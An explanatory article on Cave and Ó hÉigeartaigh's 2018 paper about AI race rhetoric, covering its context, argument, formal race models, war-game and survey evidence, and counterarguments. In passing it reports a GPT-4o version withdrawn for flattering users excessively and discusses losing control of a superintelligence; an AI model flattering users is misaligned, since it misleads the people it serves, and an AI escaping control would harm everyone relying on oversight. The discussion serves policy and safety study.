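# Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018)

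## What were Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh responding to in 2017?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) is a five-page conference paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on how people talk about competition in artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that describing AI development as a race for lasting power over rivals has dangers separate from those of a real race, because it can encourage developers to skimp on safety and oversight and can raise the risk of conflict. They also ask what AI researchers should do about it and suggest ways of describing AI development that would favour cooperation.

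Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were executive directors of two research centres at the University of Cambridge. Cave ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. They dated their paper 15 November 2017, and it was presented on 2 February 2018 in New Orleans, at the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The organisers' draft programme, AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)* (2018), gave it ten minutes, including questions, in a session on governance. The title there was still *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*. The title in the proceedings (pages 36–40) includes "for Strategic Advantage".

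The paper shared the conference's best paper award with a study of how to visualise what a deep reinforcement learning model is doing, according to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018). The Partnership on AI, which brings together the world's leading AI firms, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). Its members included some of the companies whose rivalry worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

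### The competition of 2016 and 2017

In their abstract, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh tie talk of an AI race to "real shifts in strategy": companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and states were announcing that they meant to lead the world in AI.

The competition for researchers was the older of these developments. In 2016 The Economist, in *Million dollar babies*, reported fears that Google might gain "something close to an intellectual monopoly". Anthony Goldbloom, of the data-science competition site Kaggle, compared Google's position with the concentration of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Worry about a single dominant firm had already led Elon Musk and other technology bosses to pledge more than $1 billion to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory that planned to publish its research. OpenAI also hoped to attract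 researchers, which added to the competition for them. Governments wanted researchers too. Canada announced a $125 million national strategy in its 2017 budget, and the first of the four goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* was to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates.

China's ambitions were much larger. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and less than two weeks later a group of China specialists published the whole text in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan's opening paragraph includes the aim "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI". By 2020 China was to be level with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technology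 was to be the best in the world, and by 2030 the country was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

The rest of the plan is less confident than the phrase about first movers suggests. The drafters conceded that China lagged behind the developed countries, lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. They endorsed open-source sharing, wanted China to take part in the global management of AI, and asked for development that would be "safe, reliable, and controllable". They also wrote that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China therefore had to seize the initiative. A race can escalate in this way even when every participant believes it is only catching up. A researcher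 on the podcast Computer Says Maybe blames the media's reception of the plan for much of what followed, arguing that journalists and commentators helped to make AI the centre of a contest between the United States and China at a time when China saw itself as the underdog.

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after the plan, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region for the start of the school year, with more than a million schoolchildren expected online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He told them that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a line that people still quote. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took the words from the state-funded broadcaster RT. The news agency AP, in *Putin* (2017), reported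 that he also called it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and promised that Russia would share its know-how. In context, the remark is at least as much a warning as a boast. But the short version spread, and even people who disliked race talk repeated it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, the slides for a talk, put Putin's sentence above China's first-mover line and left out the part about monopoly.

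American fears of losing to China also date from 2017, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article relies largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view, but one of its examples comes from New Yorker reporting. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

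### Races, arms races and talk of races

Altman's pitch is an example of race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others will lose, whether or not it is one. In an actual race, developers or states hurry to get ahead of each other. Either can occur without the other. If the official was right, nobody had evidence for the Chinese sprint that Altman described. The companies bidding for researchers were really competing, whether or not anyone called it a race.

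The word "race" also brings in assumptions that may not fit the competition it describes. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that most readers take a finish line for granted. Hiring has no finish line, because a firm that loses a researcher to a rival this year can hire another next year, and both firms may keep making money from AI for decades.

An arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces. It usually has no finish line, because each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more. The term is too narrow for China's plan, which covered national defence and the sharing of technology between civilian and military users, but also factories, hospitals, schools and courts. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also look beyond weapons. They write in the abstract that race rhetoric appears "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly".

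How much a race matters depends on what the runner-up gets. In a winner-take-all contest, whoever comes first gets nearly all the benefit. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, illustrates the point with the atomic bomb. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany had done so. It is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. The technology was the same in both cases, so whether a contest is winner-take-all depends on the relations between the rivals as well as the invention.

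The "strategic advantage" in the paper's title is a technological lead that gives a state or company lasting power over its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, which he called a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his description of it as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Nobody was close to that in 2017. In his 2019 slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the AI competition of the day from a possible race to AGI. He saw the existing competition as many different contests with different and changing leaders, and some of it as a useful spur to innovation. He called AGI a speculative prospect that might one day start a race with no room for many winners, and added under the same heading that "Beliefs matter". A government that thinks second place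 is worthless has a reason to hurry whether or not it is right, so the way people talked about AI could be worth studying even when no one was near a decisive lead.

### Earlier warnings

People had suspected for at least four years that talk about a race might start one. Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute, a group working to reduce future suffering, first wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) in December 2013 and last updated it in February 2016. He thought that governments might well be the first to build AGI, and that an arms race between them would encourage risk-taking, citing a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for the second point. A friend then warned that if the idea became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing sooner, leaving less time for work on safety.

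Tomasik found some support for the friend's view in a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had discussed the dangers of advanced AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, and asked whether the American government might try to stop its development. The consensus was that the government would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that a military audience will readily treat a warning about AI as a reason to build it.

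Even so, Tomasik's gut feeling was that open discussion was "not too risky". Powerful AI was already common in popular films, so keeping quiet would do little to contain the idea. Governments would have to understand the technology before they could verify any limits on it, and starting to think about it decades ahead would give them time to negotiate and less reason to panic. He thought an explicit warning about an arms race also made a better case for global governance than a general appeal to goodwill. If all this proved wrong, he wrote, one could still promote international cooperation without explaining why.

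By the autumn of 2017, part of this reasoning was out of date. Heads of government and state planners were speaking publicly about leadership in AI, so keeping quiet was no longer much of an option. They had started early, as Tomasik hoped, but the statements that spread were about ruling the world and moving first.

AI researchers had meanwhile adopted a principle against racing. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Under "Race Avoidance" the participants agreed that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". That August, Conn (2017) collected reactions to this principle for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected the principle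 to be hard to police. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought that a cooperative research culture would have to come first. The psychologist Joshua Greene argued that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is the belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you.

Race framing encourages the belief Greene holds, but the principle covers only what teams do, not how people describe it. Conn's own article illustrates this gap by giving readers who want advice on avoiding a race several reasons to join one. She writes that the first to achieve a breakthrough "are the winners" and that companies cannot survive unless they compete, and she quotes Musk as saying that they "kind of have to race".

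Ó hÉigeartaigh had run into the same problem. On 29 May 2017 he took part in a workshop in Prague at GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, which was preparing a prize competition on how to avoid an AI race. Cave did not take part. In the write-up, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017), Ó hÉigeartaigh and his five co-authors urged AI developers to avoid a race in which safety work stops being a priority. But they also stated flatly that "first-mover advantage will be decisive" in determining the winner, since the first AGI would improve too fast for others to catch up. The Chinese planners also wrote of first-mover advantage, though with less at stake.

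Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended GoodAI's second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, about a month before the date on their paper. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership list fourteen participants and report a more careful discussion. The group distinguished a winner-takes-all race, in which one actor gets AGI years before everyone else, from a "co-evolutionary" race, in which several actors advance at a similar level, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. It worked on the assumption that the world was in neither race in 2017. Companies were competing to build ever more capable narrow AI (systems for particular tasks) and to hire the people who could build it. A widely recognised winner-takes-all race might follow in perhaps fifteen years. Some participants doubted that a race was bad at all, and the organisers planned to drop "avoidance" from the competition's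 title because they would rather guide the race than prevent it.

The Tokyo group had a different concern about language. Rosa and colleagues warn against "fearmongering" in the media, mainly because it might lead to overregulation and damage constructive debate. They do not consider that well-meaning people who calmly use the word "race" might make developers and governments hurry.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh took up that possibility. Tomasik's friend had seen the core of the mechanism in 2013, but he was worried about letting governments know how much was at stake. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the race narrative itself, and assessed its risks and those of an actual race separately. They also offered an alternative to silence. The paper was addressed to AI researchers at a conference, and if researchers help to decide how the public and politicians picture their work, they can choose a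 different picture.

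## What does the paper argue?

The argument starts from three dangers. Describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. If a race does begin, it can do harm even without a winner. The third danger is that a winning company or state may end up with more power than anyone should have.

The danger from framing AI development as a race was the least familiar of these. Rosa and colleagues' write-up of the October 2017 Tokyo workshop listed two pitfalls of a race to powerful AI: developers might neglect safety procedures or agreements in order to use the technology sooner, and most people might not share in its benefits. Both can happen without anyone talking about a race. When CSER announced the paper's award in January 2018, it mentioned only the risks of the race narrative, not those of an actual race. Thilo Hagendorff cited the paper for the distinction between the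 two in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI.

### Harm from talk alone

In their abstract, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh give two examples of harm, "corner-cutting on safety and governance" and a greater risk of conflict. They link these to the race narrative and an actual race together, without saying which of the two causes which harm. An actual race could lead to either harm more directly than the narrative, which would have to influence what people believe first.

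Suppose a minister announces that whichever country comes second in AI will be at the mercy of the first. Even if no laboratory changes its plans, the minister's regulators, who had meant to spend a year consulting doctors, trade unions and independent scientists about AI in hospitals, must now defend the delay. Governance is especially vulnerable to this pressure because good rules take time, much of it spent listening to people who do not build the technology. Officials in a rival country cannot see inside foreign laboratories, so they treat the speech as evidence of what is happening there and put more money into their own. The minister can then cite this spending as proof that the race was real all along.

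One of the main arguments in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that trying to build AGI first is advantageous, is also that racing makes opponents more likely to race. On the view it criticises, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If that were right, race talk would do little extra harm, since everyone would race anyway. Such talk is most dangerous when a rival would hold back if it expected the other side to hold back too.

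Describing AI development as a race can also do harm without starting one. The EA Forum, a discussion site about using evidence to do the most good, has an entry called *AI race* that cites the paper on this point. According to the entry, winner-take-all talk by public leaders and intellectuals is "likely to hinder cooperation and exacerbate conflict". For example, two companies that find the same dangerous fault in their models might ordinarily warn each other. If they have come to see each other as enemies, they may not, even if neither is rushing.

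Hagendorff similarly claims in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely, along with cooperation and dialogue between research groups. But he gives the narrative and the reality the same effects, so his claim doesn't help show how much harm the narrative adds. He also thinks an AI race had long been under way. If so, it was already hard by 2019 to observe the effect of race framing on its own.

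### Racing and winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh write of a race "incentivising" corner-cutting, which is a weaker claim than that it forces anyone to cut corners. Suppose two companies each plan six months of safety tests before releasing a new model. One cuts its tests to three months to be first to market, and the other does the same to keep up. Neither gains on the other, and both release models with half the testing they wanted.

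*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, treats the AI race as a collective action problem in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and their relative positions barely change. According to the survey, companies often cut planned safety evaluations short when a rival announces a breakthrough. Publicly traded companies must also show progress every quarter, while some safety work takes years.

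Companies also have reasons to be careful. A company that releases a faulty product may lose customers or face a lawsuit, which can cost more than a few weeks' lead is worth. So one would expect companies to cut the most corners where the harm would fall on other people or appear only after the race was over.

Some of the risk of conflict comes from the corner-cutting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which lists the paper among critiques of the AI arms race, describes how unreliable AI in a country's critical infrastructure could cause strategic and tactical mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. Fear of losing could also lead to conflict more directly, because a state that believes its rival is about to gain a lasting lead has a reason to use sabotage or force to prevent it.

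Winning the race creates a different danger by concentrating power. Being fastest does not make a company or state fit to hold a strategic advantage, and winning by cutting corners suggests that it is unfit. Even a winner with good intentions may later come under worse leaders.

People who trust their own side will probably find this the least persuasive of the paper's worries, because they see concentrated power as a threat only when the other side has it. An American official could accept that victory by one group would be dangerous and conclude that America had better win. This worry is also hard to reconcile with the paper's worry about race framing, because explaining the danger of victory means saying that the winner would get enormous power, which is what makes people want to race.

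### Races against imaginary rivals

A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes two cases in the history of nuclear weapons in which people hurried to beat a rival who was far behind.

In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, when the United States was actually ahead. The Army and the Navy had doubts about the gap, but others sidelined them, and the government kept information about the real Soviet forces secret for years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American sprint to catch up brought intercontinental ballistic missiles sooner, and these leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of an attack. Better intelligence could have delayed them. Key participants, such as the nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, later called their involvement the greatest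 mistake of their lives. The false belief in a Soviet lead caused a sprint that put both sides in more danger and gave neither a lasting victory.

The other case is the German atomic bomb. Fear of it was the key motivation for most of the scientists who called for the American bomb programme or worked on it, including Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, but Germany never came close to building one. This is the more uncomfortable precedent for the researchers the paper addresses, because these scientists did not get the idea of a race from politicians. Einstein and Szilard took it to President Roosevelt themselves in a 1939 letter.

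Neither case proves that fears about AI are mistaken. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so it was reasonable to worry about a German bomb, and the worry looks misplaced only in hindsight. In both cases, people were also wrong about what a rival had built or was close to building. China's ambition to lead the world in AI, by contrast, is public, though people can still exaggerate how close China is or what it would do with a lead.

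### The choice for researchers

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh explore "the role of the research community" in responding to these risks. Researchers had some power in 2017 because they were scarce, and companies competing to hire them had reason to care what they thought. Journalists and officials also depend on researchers to explain the technology. If researchers had described AI development as cooperative, that would have been partly true of their own work. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), there was substantial cooperation between universities, companies and other organisations at the time, and the harmful dynamic was among states.

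Researchers who worry about a race still face an awkward choice. They can say nothing and leave politicians and salespeople to describe their field, or they can warn that a race would be dangerous, in which case they repeat the idea of a race and may have to explain how big the prize is. Even the Asilomar principle that teams should cooperate, which Conn discussed in August 2017, is titled "Race Avoidance".

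The paper's own reception suggests that the problem is real. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares AI development to a winner-take-all contest, then cites the paper, which warns about the dangers of race rhetoric, as the source for a list of the rewards of coming first: more customers, the pick of researchers and data, and influence over industry standards. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites it for the growth of arms-race rhetoric, then repeats Putin's remark about the leader in AI but omits what he said about monopoly. The EA Forum entry begins by defining an AI race as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first. But it soon describes technology races in general as winner-take-all, and adds that people generally believe the benefits to be very large in the case of AI. Its caution that such descriptions may be hazardous comes several paragraphs later.

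These are weak grounds for alarm because most readers of such works already worry about AI, and a citation in a survey has probably never led a general to act faster. However, it is hard to warn people about a race without also explaining why they might want to win it.

Some people deliberately use the AI race to argue for safety. A March 2023 post listed on the EA Forum, for example, is titled "Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). A government set on winning may not listen to any other argument. The drawback is that every such appeal presupposes that winning is the goal.

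Warnings can also backfire by encouraging secrecy. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formal model, teams that have information about capabilities in the race run greater risks than teams that have none. According to the EA Forum entry, the modellers caution that teams might become more secretive if this result became widely known, which would make it harder for rivals to build trust.

### Other ways to describe the same work

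Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh look for ways to frame "the rush to develop powerful AI" that would "foster collaboration and responsible progress". They do not deny that there is a rush. They say they explore the alternatives only briefly, and the paper had little room for more, as it is five pages long and also covers the risks and the role of researchers. CSER described this part of the paper slightly differently, as being about "alternative ways to develop AI". The difference matters because a company can call its work a shared project without changing how it does that work.

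One alternative to the race framing is to describe AI as a common effort against problems that every country has, such as disease. Even documents that people quote as evidence of a race contain language that fits this description. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that China's 2017 plan included the aim of "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society", which could have become as well known as the line about first movers.

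One could also stress that hospitals, power grids and aircraft around the world will depend on AI, so all countries can learn from an accident in one. This requires less of rivals than a common purpose does. Airlines, for example, compete hard for passengers and still learn from each other's crashes. A company could also present careful development as a way to earn the public's trust, which one reckless firm might lose for the whole industry. Because that argument appeals to self-interest, it may last longer than an appeal to goodwill, but only if customers and voters can tell a careful company from a careless one.

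In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff argues that people can reframe the AI race as global cooperation only if they stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. If he is right, a new vocabulary will not achieve much by itself.

A cooperative framing can also be false. If a rival is hurrying towards a strategic advantage, a government that describes AI as a joint project may mislead its citizens and leave them unprepared. Race framing exaggerates the threat when the rival isn't racing. The choice between them therefore depends partly on what rivals are doing, as well as on which framing has better effects.

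### What the argument depends on

Most of the premises are claims about how people and states behave, so evidence could support or undermine them. In the paper's abstract, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh give examples for only part of the first premise and assert or assume everything else.

1. Race talk about AI is spreading, and it reflects real changes in strategy. This is empirical. The examples, competition for researchers and China's goals, support the part about strategy. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites the paper for the spread of the rhetoric, so it is not independent confirmation.

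2. Race framing changes what developers and governments do, beyond what the existing competition would have led them to do anyway. This is also empirical. Without it, racing might still be dangerous, but talking about a race would not be a separate danger.

3. Racing makes AI less safe. This is empirical too, and plausible, but even *Against racing to AGI* treats the idea that "racing increases various risks" as a central assumption of its arguments.

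4. Racing makes conflict more likely. This is an empirical claim for which nuclear history offers some support, though a missile is a weapon from the start and most AI is not.

5. Whoever won would gain lasting power and should not have it. The first half is a forecast about a technology that did not exist in 2017. The second is a judgement about whom to trust, and more data would not settle it.

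6. AI researchers can influence how other people describe AI. This is empirical, and it may be less true of presidents than of journalists.

7. A cooperative description would change behaviour even if the rewards for coming first stayed the same. This is empirical and perhaps the hardest to believe. If words can start a race they might also slow one down, but a government can act on fear alone, whereas to act on reassurance it has to trust its rival.

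## Do race talk and racing make AI more dangerous?

There is much more evidence that racing makes AI less safe than that race talk causes racing. Some of the evidence on racing comes from a mathematical model that is older than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. The model's creators thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions.

### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

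A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff from winning is then also about s − Δ, because success is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses the level at which these payoffs are equal:

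s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can afford complete safety. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the gap between the teams are the same in every row. Only the teams' feelings about losing differ.

Race talk could raise enmity, e in the model, because a government that hears for years that losing to its rival would be a catastrophe may come to believe it. Race talk could also make a leader underestimate its lead. At e = 0.4, a leader that thought it was ahead by 0.1 instead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. But Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a given. They suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects,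 and they offer no evidence that race talk raises it.

The most surprising result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead.

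Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this last difference to the extreme assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. In their own model, luck also affects who wins. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut corners when they learn that they are close. Full information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very decisive. So correcting an exaggerated story about a rival could calm a race if the rival is far behind, but accurate news that it is close could do the opposite.

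They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side is tempted to leave the safety work to others. Enmity still raises the risk in their version, so the finding about enmity looks more robust than the one about information.

### How people and companies behave

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in a simulated race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a risk carried only by the player who chose it. This risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos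 and Han conclude that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. An AI company might well be less careful than these players, because it would not bear all the harm from an accident. But the competition was the same in every version, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without it.

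Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe a role-playing game that is closer to international politics. They ran 43 sessions of the game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, typically the American and the Chinese, and two play technology companies. The teams are trying to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team picks two policy moves and divides up its research effort, in secret if it chooses. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with the help of dice.

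No team ever delayed deploying such AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, and those who played companies often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but they often broke the agreement. However, several teams often reached the goal on the same turn, leaving no single winner.

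These games are better at showing what could go wrong than how likely it is. The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the study, and two of the study's authors had posts at CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre. The facilitators completed their record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so a British student may have had to guess how a Chinese leader would act. The rules also let companies get ahead of governments unless the governments act early. Every game was a race, so there were no games without one for comparison.

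In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He writes that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of this, but Brundage argues that companies should then also have been fixing more of the easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. This is decent evidence that competition shortens testing, although he cannot separate the effect of rivalry with China from that of ordinary commercial pressure.

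### Does talk make people race?

Race talk might spread fear of falling behind, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test different ways of describing their game. To find out whether the wording matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same competition and compare what they did.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried something similar early on, in a survey experiment on the American public published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They tested messages about an arms race between the United States and China, and concluded that communicating its dangers "requires explaining policy trade-offs". They also noted that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions, and called for research on how accurate information about both countries would affect public opinion. But even a good survey of this kind can only measure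 what citizens think a government should do, and can't show that a laboratory shortens its tests or that a minister raises a budget.

More recent polls suggest that the public can want to lead in AI without wanting to cut corners. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that support for American dominance tends to rise with age and is higher among men. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. These results don't suggest that years of race talk have persuaded most Americans that speed matters more than safety. However, the people who decide how long a company tests its models may react differently than voters do.

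The evidence that race talk causes racing is therefore weak, because none of these studies compares developers or officials who hear race talk with others who do not. The history of the missile gap offers some support, since a false belief did start a rapid arms buildup. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also documents the open use of race language to oppose regulation, which at least suggests that people who want fewer rules expect such language to help them.

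Otherwise the case rests on a plausible spiral in which each country treats the other's spending as proof of a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Both are predictions about how governments would react, and they would be hard to test without access to what officials say in private.

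### The case for trying to win

Some people who talk about a race agree that it is dangerous but think gentler language will not prevent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it complete military dominance. He compares a lead of one to three years with the technological gap that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He writes that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful." Any government that took the risks seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty, and would fear that its rival had seen the same.

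His alternative is for the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead and use some of it to work on safety. A country could pause for six months at a critical moment if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He acknowledges that the risks are greatest in a tight race.

In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner wants to increase Δ, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would reduce e. Either change would let the leader be more careful. But a sprint to increase the lead may also increase the enmity, and the lead may not last. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and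 chipmaking machinery have lasted for decades, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy. Aschenbrenner worries about leaks too, and expects China to steal American algorithms unless the laboratories lock down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also take a contest over superintelligence seriously, but *Against racing to AGI* explains that they propose deterrence rather than racing. Each state would know that rivals might sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, so no state would start one. The main attraction of this plan is that it does not require trust. But each state would need to know what its rivals were building, and a false report could lead a state to bomb a data centre. Better algorithms might also make huge data centres unnecessary one day, leaving no obvious target to threaten.

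A different objection is that speed might make the world safer. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with this kind of uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and had crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. If AGI came quickly and in plain view, she argues, states would have less time to misjudge each other. They could also use AGI to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions.

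Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. Governments would have to be able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power, but racing gives both sides a reason to be secretive. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out. Openness would not always help if Emery and colleagues are right that rivals who discover they are close may cut more corners. Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the uncertainty will last. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the dangerous period will be short even if nobody hurries, and there will be little time to prepare for what follows.

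### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is why racing is self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack to prevent it. They cite the Intelligence Rising games in support, so those games should not count as separate evidence. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, a handful of people would have the means to overpower their own democracy.

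Katzke and Futerman say that if governments understand these dangers, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race, while in a prisoner's dilemma the only stable outcome is that both race.

One of their examples shows how a country's decision to build superintelligence can depend on what it expects a rival to do. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then choose to build. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%. Race talk could change the decision by raising that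 estimate from 5% to 20%, even if nothing in China had changed.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs step by step. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. The paper then lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 points to 1, because such a race could lead to war or loss of control. It also lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. A country that races alone then gets no more than it would if neither raced.

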